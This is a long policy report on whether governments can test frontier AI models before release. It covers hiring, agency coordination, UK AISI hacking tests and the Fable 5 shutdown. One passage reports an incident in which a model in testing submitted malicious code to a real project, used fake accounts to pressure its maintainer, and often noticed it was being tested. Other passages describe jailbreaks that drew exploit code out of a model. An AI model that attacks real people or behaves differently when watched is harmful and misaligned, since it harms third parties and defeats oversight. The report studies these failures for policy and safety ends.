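| Direct hire | People in fields with a severe shortage, since the agency can skip the usual ranking of applicants | Normal ceiling, just under $200,000 in 2026 | Permanent or fixed |
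| Excepted service | Specialists whom an agency recruits outside the competitive system | Usually the same ceiling | Permanent or fixed |
| Term appointment | People for a project with an end date | Usually the same ceiling | Normally up to four years |
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, some non-profits and federally funded research centres | Salary from the home employer, which the agency can reimburse | Two years, renewable for two more |
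| Tech Force, announced in December 2025 | Mostly engineers early in their careers | About $150,000 to $200,000 | Two years |

The government can also pay about $250,000 for a few posts it considers critical. Frontier developers often offer experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares, so a government is unlikely to outbid them. It has a better chance of hiring people who want the work itself or who expect time in government to help their careers.

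Borrowing staff from universities looks like the best way to get biologists and some model evaluators, because the pay ceiling does not apply and they can return to their old jobs. But the law doesn't cover staff on loan from AI companies, who have the most recent experience. The Tech Force could supply engineers to build testing software, but is less likely to supply people with ten years' experience of breaking into networks.

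Conflict-of-interest rules apply whichever of these routes a government uses. Federal criminal law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or their spouse's. A former OpenAI engineer who still held shares in the company could not review its next model, and might also have to stay out of reviews of close rivals. The engineer could sell the shares if the company allowed it, or ask for a waiver. A large department could manage without the engineer on those reviews, but a centre with 20 staff and five developers to review could not do so for long.

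Congress should keep the conflict-of-interest rule, because it is hard to trust a tester who could make a lot of money from a favourable result. But the rule most affects the people who know frontier models best. The government already helps by letting officials defer tax on assets they have to sell. It would help more by quickly telling each recruit what they must do with their shares, before they resign from their old job.

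Citizenship is another obstacle. Most federal civil service jobs are open only to US citizens, which rules out many researchers at American AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. It is harder to put foreign recruits on secret work, because the standard security clearances usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten.

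### Who has come and gone

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April, the White House dismissed a new director within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been acting director since then, and other staff have also left.

CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump and has scaled back its help for operators of critical infrastructure, according to McKay (2026) in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*. Starks (2026), in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, puts the departures at around 1,000 and describes a bill from three senior House Democrats that would make the agency assess the workforce it needs, much as military branches do.

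These losses affect controlled releases even though CISA does not lead the testing. CAISI might discover that a model can break into the control systems of small water companies and tell CISA the same day. CISA would then have to contact hundreds of operators, many without their own security specialist, and help them make repairs before the model's release. Hiring more testers at CAISI would not replace the CISA staff needed for that work.

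UK AISI has recruited more easily. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. But by November 2026 the institute listed Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and took a second role as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

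Some turnover is healthy in a field that changes this fast, and people who leave may bring an understanding of government to a university or a developer. UK AISI had no open technical vacancies that November, which is harder to interpret. It may have filled all its posts, or the flat budget may have left no money for new ones.

### Why an expert would stay

Low pay explains some departures, but the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty suggest another reason in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007). They model officials deciding whether to put effort into learning about policy. Slackers don't care what the policy is, while zealots do. Civil servants earn much the same whether or not they become experts, so money gives neither type a good reason to learn. Zealots will learn if they expect to use the knowledge to improve policy, but they need secure jobs and some discretion from lawmakers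 to do so.

A much cruder version of the argument shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose an official learns only if

*s × d × v > c*

where *s* is the chance of still being in the job when the knowledge matters, *d* is the chance that superiors will act on it, *v* is how much the official values the better policy, and *c* is the cost of learning. Let *v* be 40 and *c* be 10. An official with a 90% chance of staying and a 60% chance of influence has an expected gain of 21.6, so learning is worthwhile. If those chances fall to 50% and 40%, the expected gain is 8 and the official does not bother. For a slacker *v* is zero, so even a job for life makes no difference.

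Under the full model, a government gets experts only by accepting people with strong views. Someone who takes a large pay cut to test models at CAISI probably worries about AI more than most people do. That person may be very good at the job and still lean towards caution. Sacks doubts METR's independence because he suspects this kind of bias. Replacing such people with officials who have no interest in the subject might remove the bias, but the government would probably lose their skill too.

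*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, by Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, uses federal career records from 1988 to 2011. It found that presidential elections increased departures among senior career officials, especially in agencies whose views differed from the new president's. This fits the theory that people leave when they expect to lose influence. The theory also holds that those who stay learn less, which the study does not show.

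UK AISI's record only partly fits the theory. Its staff have a good deal of influence. They see models before release, developers change safeguards in response to their findings, and the institute promises direct lines to the prime minister's office in its adverts. This influence probably helped attract more than 100 technical staff, but Irving and Gal still left.

AI testers also differ from the officials in Gailmard and Patty's model. Those officials' knowledge is useful mainly inside an agency, so an official who loses the job loses most of the benefit of having learned it. A hacker who spends two years testing frontier models at CAISI learns skills that any AI developer would pay for. An insecure job would not stop that person from learning, but it would make an outside offer more tempting.

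Some officials need permanent posts because they hold knowledge that only the government uses, such as how the classified benchmark works, why testers dropped an earlier version, and which clause in a developer's access agreement caused trouble last time. Two-year terms could suit many of the testers, provided they do not all leave in the same month.

### What skilled public teams have done

UK AISI's latest hacking tests are the best evidence of what a well-funded public team can do. The institute built harder test networks after Mythos Preview beat the earlier ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find a way into a network when the builders had not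 deliberately left one.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on it from 10 to 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
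| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, and the institute's results support that rating. A government without its own testers would have had to rely on the company's rating.

The result has important limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public version. The test is still useful to officials who want to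 know what a thief could do with the model's files.

UK AISI had money, skilled staff, outside help and an expert design review, but its setup error still gave the models more access than it intended. A smaller team in a hurry would probably make more such errors and catch fewer of them.

Zero Energy also shows why testers are worth more than the computing power they use. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000, while building the network would have cost about £310,000 if five people had worked on it for five months at a full cost of £150,000 a year each. Yet once GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts, the success rate could no longer show whether the next model was better. That result fits any true success rate above about 78%. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer".

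The UK AI Security Institute also found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Officials can use this gap as a rough limit on how long a controlled release can keep similar capabilities from attackers. If developers restrict a model for a year, attackers may have an open-weight model of similar ability well before the year is over.

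NIST's cryptographers showed how quickly experts can respond when a question falls within their field. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and it urged organisations to move to them much faster. Outside cryptographers also judged that the published work did not threaten encryption in use.

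Three days was enough partly because NIST had opened a public competition for these standards in 2016, and its staff had been comparing attacks on lattice systems ever since. Anthropic's proofs also came in a form that computers could check, according to the security news site The Record. The cryptographers could therefore spend less time looking for errors and more on what the results meant for real systems. A newly hired team with the same proofs would not have known the standards as well.

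NIST's public statement was short. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that it names no algorithms and doesn't seem to address the findings that have alarmed people, which AI companies had disclosed privately before the NSA's warning. He understands that the outside experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy, and complains that people who make cybersecurity policy often lack the background to evaluate it. NIST may well have had more to say about the private findings, but organisations planning expensive repairs did not hear it and so could not use it.

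### When a test reaches the outside world

Testing a dangerous model can put people at risk. In July 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI said that no harm resulted.

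When the testers later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet it often classified such an attack as harmful when they asked about it separately. So testers cannot rely on instructions, or on a model's answers about harm, to keep it from attacking real people.

Testers need technical barriers. Secure computing engineers can give the model copies of the websites and software projects it needs and block its connection to the real ones. If a test has to use the internet, a person should approve each message or code submission before it leaves the network. Testers also need an alarm that works at night, and the person on duty needs authority to stop the run without asking a manager.

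These barriers can also make tests less realistic. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario but more often said that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear in a real setting. A sealed network with fake websites is safer than the internet, but a model can more easily recognise it as fake. Making it more convincing takes time from the same few engineers who keep it secure, and a centre with CAISI's budget might be tempted to do without those engineers.

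### Borrowed testers and automated ones

A government doesn't have to employ every tester itself. UK AISI hired outside help for Zero Energy. In the United States, federally funded research centres could help, and Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would use them as assessors. It names MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. Liu concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. The added time is the bigger worry, since the review window lasts at most 30 days.

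Private firms can also measure things that a public test misses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, so Irregular could still measure an improvement in the next model, whereas Zero Energy's success rate had already reached its maximum.

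The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. This may be chance, but it could also mean that different things are hard for models than for the people who write the tests. That is a good reason to use more than one group of testers.

Dean Ball doubts that the government can do this work alone, but he expects that if Congress created a legal framework for private verifiers, philanthropists without a stake in the results would provide substantial money, talent and computing power. Nobody can test this prediction until the framework exists. Private verifiers would also recruit from the same small pool of experts as the government and the developers. They could pay more than a federal agency, which would help, but new firms would not add to the number of people who already have ten years' experience.

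AI could ease the shortage more quickly. A model that can repair its own hacking tools can probably help build a simulated network, check it for setup errors and read thousands of pages of test logs. UK AISI publishes some of its testing software, including Inspect, so other governments would not have to start from nothing. People would still have to choose what to test and check a sample of the results. They should be especially careful when a model is testing another model from the same company, since the two may share blind spots.

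A trial could show how far borrowed and automated testers can be trusted. A developer could prepare 20 versions of a model and hide a known weakness in ten of them, such as a jailbreak that works only in one language. A CAISI team, a private firm and an AI system would each examine all 20 without knowing which had the weaknesses. If the AI system found nine of the ten, raised one false alarm and cost a hundredth as much as the CAISI team, CAISI's staff could leave most routine testing to it and concentrate on unusual cases. If it found only four, the staff would need to keep doing most of the work.

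Building new tests faster would be another good sign. The test network Zero Energy took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it within four days. If AI help cut the build time for the next network to two weeks without adding setup errors, even a small team might keep up. Retention will take longer to judge. If most of the people testing models at CAISI in 2026 are still there in 2028, or have handed their work to equally good successors, the low pay will have mattered less than it seems to now.

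## Which agency decides, and how far it stands from the White House

A good test result only helps if it reaches someone who can act on it. Executive Order 14409 divides the work of a controlled release among four departments and several White House offices. Other officials have since taken on parts of that work, and it isn't always clear who makes the final decision.

### Who does what

| Job | Who has it | Gap or rival claim |
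|---|---|---|
| Run unclassified tests | CAISI | No guaranteed say in what follows |
| Build the classified hacking benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA together | The order has no equivalent for biological weapons |
| Designate covered models | The NSA's director | No duty to consult Commerce or the Treasury |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer, with "the Federal Government" | The order names no agency |
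| Coordinate repairs | The Treasury's clearinghouse | CISA and NIST already track software flaws |
| Refuse a release | Nobody, under the order | Commerce did it in June with export controls |
| Coordinate the agencies | The National Cyber Director | The Super Intelligence Force, since October |

The order in the Federal Register oddly omits Commerce from the list of officials whom the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. Commerce's CAISI therefore leads the unclassified tests but has no assured say in the decision they bear on. The order also omits the Treasury, although it would have to arrange repairs if a model turned out to be dangerous. The director can still consult either department, and may well do so.

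A developer that wants to know whether its model is covered may also struggle to find the right agency to ask. Its closest contacts are probably at CAISI, which doesn't designate models. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, pointed out that the order also doesn't explain how the government will determine which models qualify.

The order gives nobody the power to veto a release, but ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to stop two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls, though his department has no guaranteed place in the designation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime.

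According to the same article, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and CAISI's Chris Fall were both holding technical meetings in Washington in June. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies in the White House thought Cairncross had shown too little urgency. A White House spokesperson replied that the two men were working closely together. The order has no procedure for settling such a dispute, so it would go to the chief of staff or the president.

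Informal arrangements sometimes work well. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to banks, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, took him seriously and helped reopen communication with Anthropic. But that depended on Bessent's access to her. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests is one reason to distrust its oversight of AI. The administration can't easily rebut that charge when access to a few people settles the outcome, even if it has behaved properly.

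### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The order gave the Treasury until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to check flaws, decide which to fix first, coordinate the distribution of patches, and coordinate software scanning so that organisations don't all search the same code.

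Coordinated scanning could save a lot of effort. Suppose an open-source library has 100 serious flaws, and ten trusted partners scan it and find 60 each. The maintainers receive 600 reports about at most 100 flaws. If the clearinghouse assigned only two partners to the library, they would find 84 flaws on average, assuming each partner's misses were random and independent of the other's. The other eight could scan code that nobody has looked at. Partners using the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws, so the eight extra scans would find even fewer new ones.

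Choosing the Treasury makes some sense because it already works with banks on their cybersecurity, and a source told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trust Bessent as a "sober actor". But CISA already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws and publishes a list of those that attackers are using, while NIST runs the national database of known flaws. A researcher who finds a serious bug now has one more federal office to consider, and the three offices could easily rank the same bug differently.

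A central list of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. The list would also be useful to the NSA for spying. The order has the Treasury consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, but doesn't forbid the agency from exploiting reported flaws before anyone has fixed them. A company that suspected the NSA of doing this might bypass the clearinghouse and report flaws directly to the maintainers. A published rule requiring that every confirmed flaw go to the people who can fix it, and barring any agency from holding it back, would deal with most of the problem.

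Little is publicly known about what the clearinghouse has done since July. The Treasury could publish a few numbers without helping attackers, such as how many duplicate reports it merged and the median time from a report to a patch. Anthropic found in May that the median for open-source projects was about two weeks. If it still is, the clearinghouse may be organising reports without speeding up patches.

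### Export licences and their 90-day clock

The US government has handled disputes between agencies over technology before. Commerce licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology, and the State, Defense and Energy departments can review the applications. The departments don't always agree, because exporters lobby Commerce while Defense considers who might use the product in a war. President Clinton's Executive Order 12981 of 1995 set a timetable for handling these disputes. The last column of the table illustrates how the same steps might fit into a 30-day review of an AI model.

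| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Days in a model review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the application and refer it | Commerce | 9 | 1 |
| Recommend approval or denial | State, Defense, Energy | 30 | 18 |
| Decide if they disagree | Chair of the Operating Committee, from Commerce | 14 | 2 |
| Appeal | A department that objects | 5 | 1 |
| Vote | Assistant secretaries | 11 | 3 |
| Appeal | A department that objects | 5 | 1 |
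| Vote | Cabinet secretaries | 11 | 3 |
| Appeal to the president | A department that objects | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **90** | **30** |

Two rules make this process work. If a department doesn't respond within its 30 days, the others treat it as having no objection, so it can't block an export by ignoring the file. An appeal also needs the signature of a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. A junior analyst who feels strongly about a case therefore has to persuade a superior that it is worth appealing, and most cases never reach that stage.

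A department that recommends denial must also give reasons and cite the law and regulation it relies on. Commerce then tells the applicant that it intends to deny the licence, explains why as far as secrecy allows, and gives the applicant 20 days to respond.

In normal times, Commerce processes licence applications quickly. According to Reuters, it handled 37,943 applications in the 2023 financial year, took 38 days on average and denied about 2%. But in August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stalled because of turmoil at the licensing bureau, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. This happened under the same timetable, which constrains the reviewing departments more than it constrains Commerce, because a company doesn't automatically get a licence when Commerce is late and the law largely prevents the company from suing over the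 delay.

Executive Order 14409 is even weaker on this point, because it creates no right that a developer could enforce in court and sets no rule for a review that is unfinished after 30 days. A developer could legally release its model on day 31, but after June it would probably want informal approval first.

The export timetable also starts only when a company applies for a licence, so it doesn't govern the earlier decision to require one, which was the decision that affected Anthropic. A process for AI models would have to cover emergency restrictions as well as ordinary reviews, or officials in a hurry would bypass it.

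Most model reviews on the illustrative timetable would finish by day 21, because the departments would agree or accept the chair's decision. Testers get only 18 days, to leave time for disputes that usually won't happen. That limit seems reasonable when a wrong decision either way would have serious consequences. The agencies could recover some of the testing time by letting tests continue during an appeal.

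### Foreign investment and the president's last word

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and offices vote, including Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and the president's science office. The committee has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation if it still has concerns, with 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. It sends the case to the president if it wants to block the deal or its members cannot agree. The president then has 15 days to announce a decision.

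In 2023, companies filed 233 full notices with CFIUS, which investigated 128 of them. Presidents have blocked only about a dozen deals since they gained the power to do so in 1988. More often, the buyer withdraws or the committee clears the purchase on conditions, such as letting only US citizens handle certain data.

The 45-day deadline can be extended in practice. The clock doesn't start until the Treasury accepts the notice as complete, and when time is running out, the companies can withdraw their notice and file it again, which starts a new 45 days. They do this voluntarily, but often because the alternative is a recommendation to block the deal. A voluntary 30-day review of a model would have the same weakness. An official could ask the developer to add one more safeguard and resubmit, and few developers would refuse.

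In the U.S. Steel case, the committee couldn't agree on whether Japan's Nippon Steel should be allowed to buy the company, and passed the decision to President Biden, who blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and let the purchase go ahead in June, with a security agreement and a special share that gives the government a say in the company. Nippon Steel had offered more investment by then, but the buyer, the target and the law were the same, and it is hard to believe that the danger to national security had changed so much in five months. A good procedure doesn't keep politics out of a president's decision, but it does let the public see which president was responsible.

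Four features of CFIUS would suit model releases:

- **A short form.** Companies can file a declaration of about five pages, which the committee assesses within 30 days. Developers could do something similar, in a few days, for minor updates to a model.
- **Conditions.** The committee can clear a deal with safeguards instead of choosing between yes and no. Reviewers of a model could ask for a stricter classifier or a later release in one risky area.
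- **Access to evidence.** A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that a Chinese-owned company, Ralls, was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it. A developer should get at least that much.
- **Analysts without a vote.** The Director of National Intelligence assesses the threat but by law has no other policy role on the committee.

Current practice on AI differs most from the two older systems in the role it gives intelligence agencies. The intelligence chief has no vote in either older system, including on the cabinet-level export board. Intelligence officials assess the threat, and others weigh it against trade, jobs and other concerns. Executive Order 14409 instead gives the determination to the head of an intelligence agency, the NSA. The break isn't total, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which votes in both older systems. But Defense has only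 one of several votes in those systems, whereas under the order its agency decides.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies' voluntary framework might fill some of these gaps, for example by naming a contact for developers or setting out what happens on day 31. Outsiders can't tell, because the White House had still not published it by mid-October.

Reporters have learned little about its content beyond the order's terms, except that it excludes open-weight models. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) wrote that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, although many details remained confidential.

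Some developers have presumably seen the framework, since the order required the agencies to design it with them. Those companies can plan a launch around the rules, while a newcomer with an equally capable model has to guess what they are. Opponents of regulation worry that large firms will capture the rules, and letting those firms help write rules that future rivals can't read makes that much easier.

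There are good reasons to keep particular files secret or to label the framework a draft, but they don't justify hiding the procedure. Developers will say more about unreleased models if they expect it to stay confidential, and foreign governments would learn something from a list of the model abilities that worry US officials. Officials may also want to try the process a few times before committing to it in public.

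Secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Suppose two companies submit models of similar ability. One gets its answer in 10 days, and the other, whose chief executive has criticised the president, waits 30. The delay may have an innocent explanation, such as a broken test, but unless the procedure is published, the second company can't point to the step that took too long. If it suspects it is being punished, it will tell the government less next time.

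The Vulnerabilities Equities Process offers a compromise, since its charter is public while the individual flaws stay secret. An AI framework could also be public, with the threshold in a classified annex. Cairncross fears that any rulebook would be out of date in 48 hours, but the agencies could post a revised version whenever they changed the procedure, and the name of the responsible official shouldn't change that often.

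### CAISI moves closer to the White House

CAISI lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its reports. The pause had no end date, but it was reportedly meant to last while the agencies carried out the June order. The last of the order's fixed deadlines passed on 1 August, and ABC News found that the centre was still not publishing reports on 8 November.

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in about three years. The old legal definition of AI still applies for now, but the order gave the science adviser until 28 November to send Congress wording for a new one. The new definition could matter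 more than the name, because limiting it to very powerful systems might take ordinary AI out of some existing programmes.

Around the same time, the administration asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials cited in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president would bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs with a budget of $10 million a year.

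The second argument has some merit, because a test result that reaches the president's staff the day it's ready is more useful than one that spends two weeks passing through NIST and Commerce. Britain's AI Security Institute is also close to the prime minister's office, and nobody dismisses its hacking tests for that reason. But it publishes many of its results, including embarrassing ones such as the attack its own test let loose in July, so researchers can compare them with other tests. CAISI has moved closer to the White House and stopped publishing, which is worse than either change alone.

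CAISI also had limited independence before. It sits inside NIST, the commerce secretary oversees NIST, and the president can dismiss the secretary. No statute protected the centre when Lutnick changed its name and mission in 2025. The main protection for its findings was the habit of writing them down and letting other people read them.

Political pressure could also distort reports in either direction. Staff might describe a routine jailbreak in alarming language if they know the White House is angry with the company, or call findings of a serious jailbreak preliminary if they know a donor's model is awaiting release. They wouldn't need to be told to do this, and because the reporting line is informal, there may be no emails for an inspector to review later.

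CAISI could reduce the risk by finalizing its findings before anyone can lobby. When a test ends, it could simultaneously send the same signed report to the developer, the NSA, the White House and the congressional committees that oversee the agencies, much as private verifiers would have to do under the FRONTIER Act. The president's staff could still disagree with CAISI or decide that the model's risk was worth taking, but they couldn't change the findings.

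### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a body that might sort out some of this confusion. He said that the Super Intelligence Force would coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States ahead, and its dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) lists its four leaders:

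- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency;
- Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring.

Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also belong to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group reports directly to Trump and Wiles.

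The Force's legal basis is thin. Trump announced it on social media, and it adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. A president can ask his officials to coordinate without permission from Congress. But he can't give them new power over companies that way, so the Force has only the powers its members already held.

Those powers might be enough for some purposes. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the Force is concentrating on existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue a company that deceives its customers, and a broken public promise can count as deception. That could give some legal weight to the accord that six companies signed in September, if their promises are specific enough. It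 wouldn't help control a release, because the FTC would normally act after a company had broken a promise, and it has no power to hold a model back for testing.

Kupor could help agencies recruit testers. His office is already expanding the Tech Force's routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists under the June order, and he could press agencies to use their faster hiring powers for testers too. He was a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm before joining the government, so he also knows many of the people the government can't afford to hire.

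It is harder to understand why the four leaders do not include Cairncross, whose job is to coordinate cybersecurity policy, or anyone who runs CAISI, CISA or the NSA. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but Executive Order 14409 gives his office no role. If the NSA designates a model and Clayton disagrees, nothing published explains whether he can overrule it.

So far the Force has done little beyond starting its 120-day period for reporting on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's responsibility for them. If the period began with the first meeting, the report is due around 12 February 2027. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the president wanted the country to stay the leader and put the interests of Americans first, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). The headline of a news agency report in Deccan Chronicle,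 *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), gives another purpose. The Force could still find that some regulation is missing, but it would have to argue against one of its stated purposes.

At the October meeting, the task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study the risks. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control and accountability of models. The second would extend the government's attention beyond hacking, the only danger the June order covers.

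The council, which Sacks co-chairs, includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Oracle's Larry Ellison, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. They know a great deal about AI, but their companies make chips, build models and rent out data centres, and all three could lose money if the council finds that frontier models need longer reviews. If they still conclude that some models do, people should take it very seriously. If they conclude that current arrangements are fine, their reasoning will matter much more than who signed, and the council should publish any dissent.

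The Force could help quickly by deciding who settles disputes between CAISI and the NSA, and telling both of them. But it also places the highest level of authority close to the president. In export licensing, a dispute reaches him only after two votes by progressively more senior officials. The Force, which coordinates everyone else, is run by an intelligence chief and answers to the president from the start.

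### Signs that the agencies can work together

Some of the evidence would be public. The government could publish a page that says which kinds of model need a review, what a developer has to submit, which official decides and when the answer is due. A company that had no part in designing the framework should be able to tell from the page whether it needs to contact the government. If two lawyers read it separately and reached opposite conclusions about the same model, the criteria would need to be clearer.

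The reasons for decisions will usually have to stay private for a while, but the official who designates or clears a model could sign a dated page giving the test results, the reasons and any department's objection. Congress's intelligence committees could read it immediately, and the public could get a summary after companies had fixed the relevant flaws. Recording objections would also make it possible to check a year later whether CAISI or the NSA had been right more often, and to adjust how much attention each gets.

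An inspector general could check ten randomly chosen reviews. The files for each should show when the developer submitted the model, which tests the agencies ran, who made the decision and why, and whether anyone at the White House intervened. If the inspector couldn't answer those questions for three or four of the ten, the administration would have a coordination problem even if every decision had turned out well.

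The agencies could run a drill before a dangerous model appears, using a hypothetical model that passes CAISI's tests but fails the NSA's. They could hold it on a Friday afternoon, with the model's launch planned for the following Thursday. The drill would show how long it takes for one named person to decide, and whether CISA learns in time to warn a rural hospital.

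## Whether officials can bargain well with companies and allies

Even when agencies agree with one another, they can only ask to see a model, because Executive Order 14409 lets the developer decide whether to show it. Only the developer can supply the unreleased model, the records of attempted misuse, and its plans for what to train next. It is also the only source of what The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that testers want, versions with reduced safeguards.

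Officials can restrict exports, cancel contracts or label a supplier a security risk. In March 2026 the Pentagon gave that label to Anthropic, which had sought limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no US company had received it before. Three episodes in 2026 tested officials' statecraft, the skill of using such power, formal and informal, with companies, allies and rivals.

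### The refusal to widen Project Glasswing

In late April Anthropic proposed giving Mythos Preview to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and computing power. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, so new partners might have slowed the model for existing users, including the NSA. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

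The White House cited no law, and the June order did not yet exist, so Anthropic could probably have gone ahead. But The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) points out that the company had only just begun to repair relations with the administration after the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic waited about five weeks, then added about 150 organisations on 2 June, twice as many as the White House had turned down. Perhaps it had met the officials' concerns by then, but nobody has published an explanation. Glasswing's existing partners were finding thousands of serious flaws at the time, so another 70 might have found many more during the wait.

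### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon researchers soon found prompts that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Several calls followed between senior officials and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026) that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. A White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to the controls as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Both accounts could be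 true if the two sides discussed the bypass for hours but only the officials considered it an emergency.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Americans could still use the models in theory, but checking users' locations would not have been enough to identify them, because a British engineer in California counts as foreign and an American in London does not. The order took effect at once and Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

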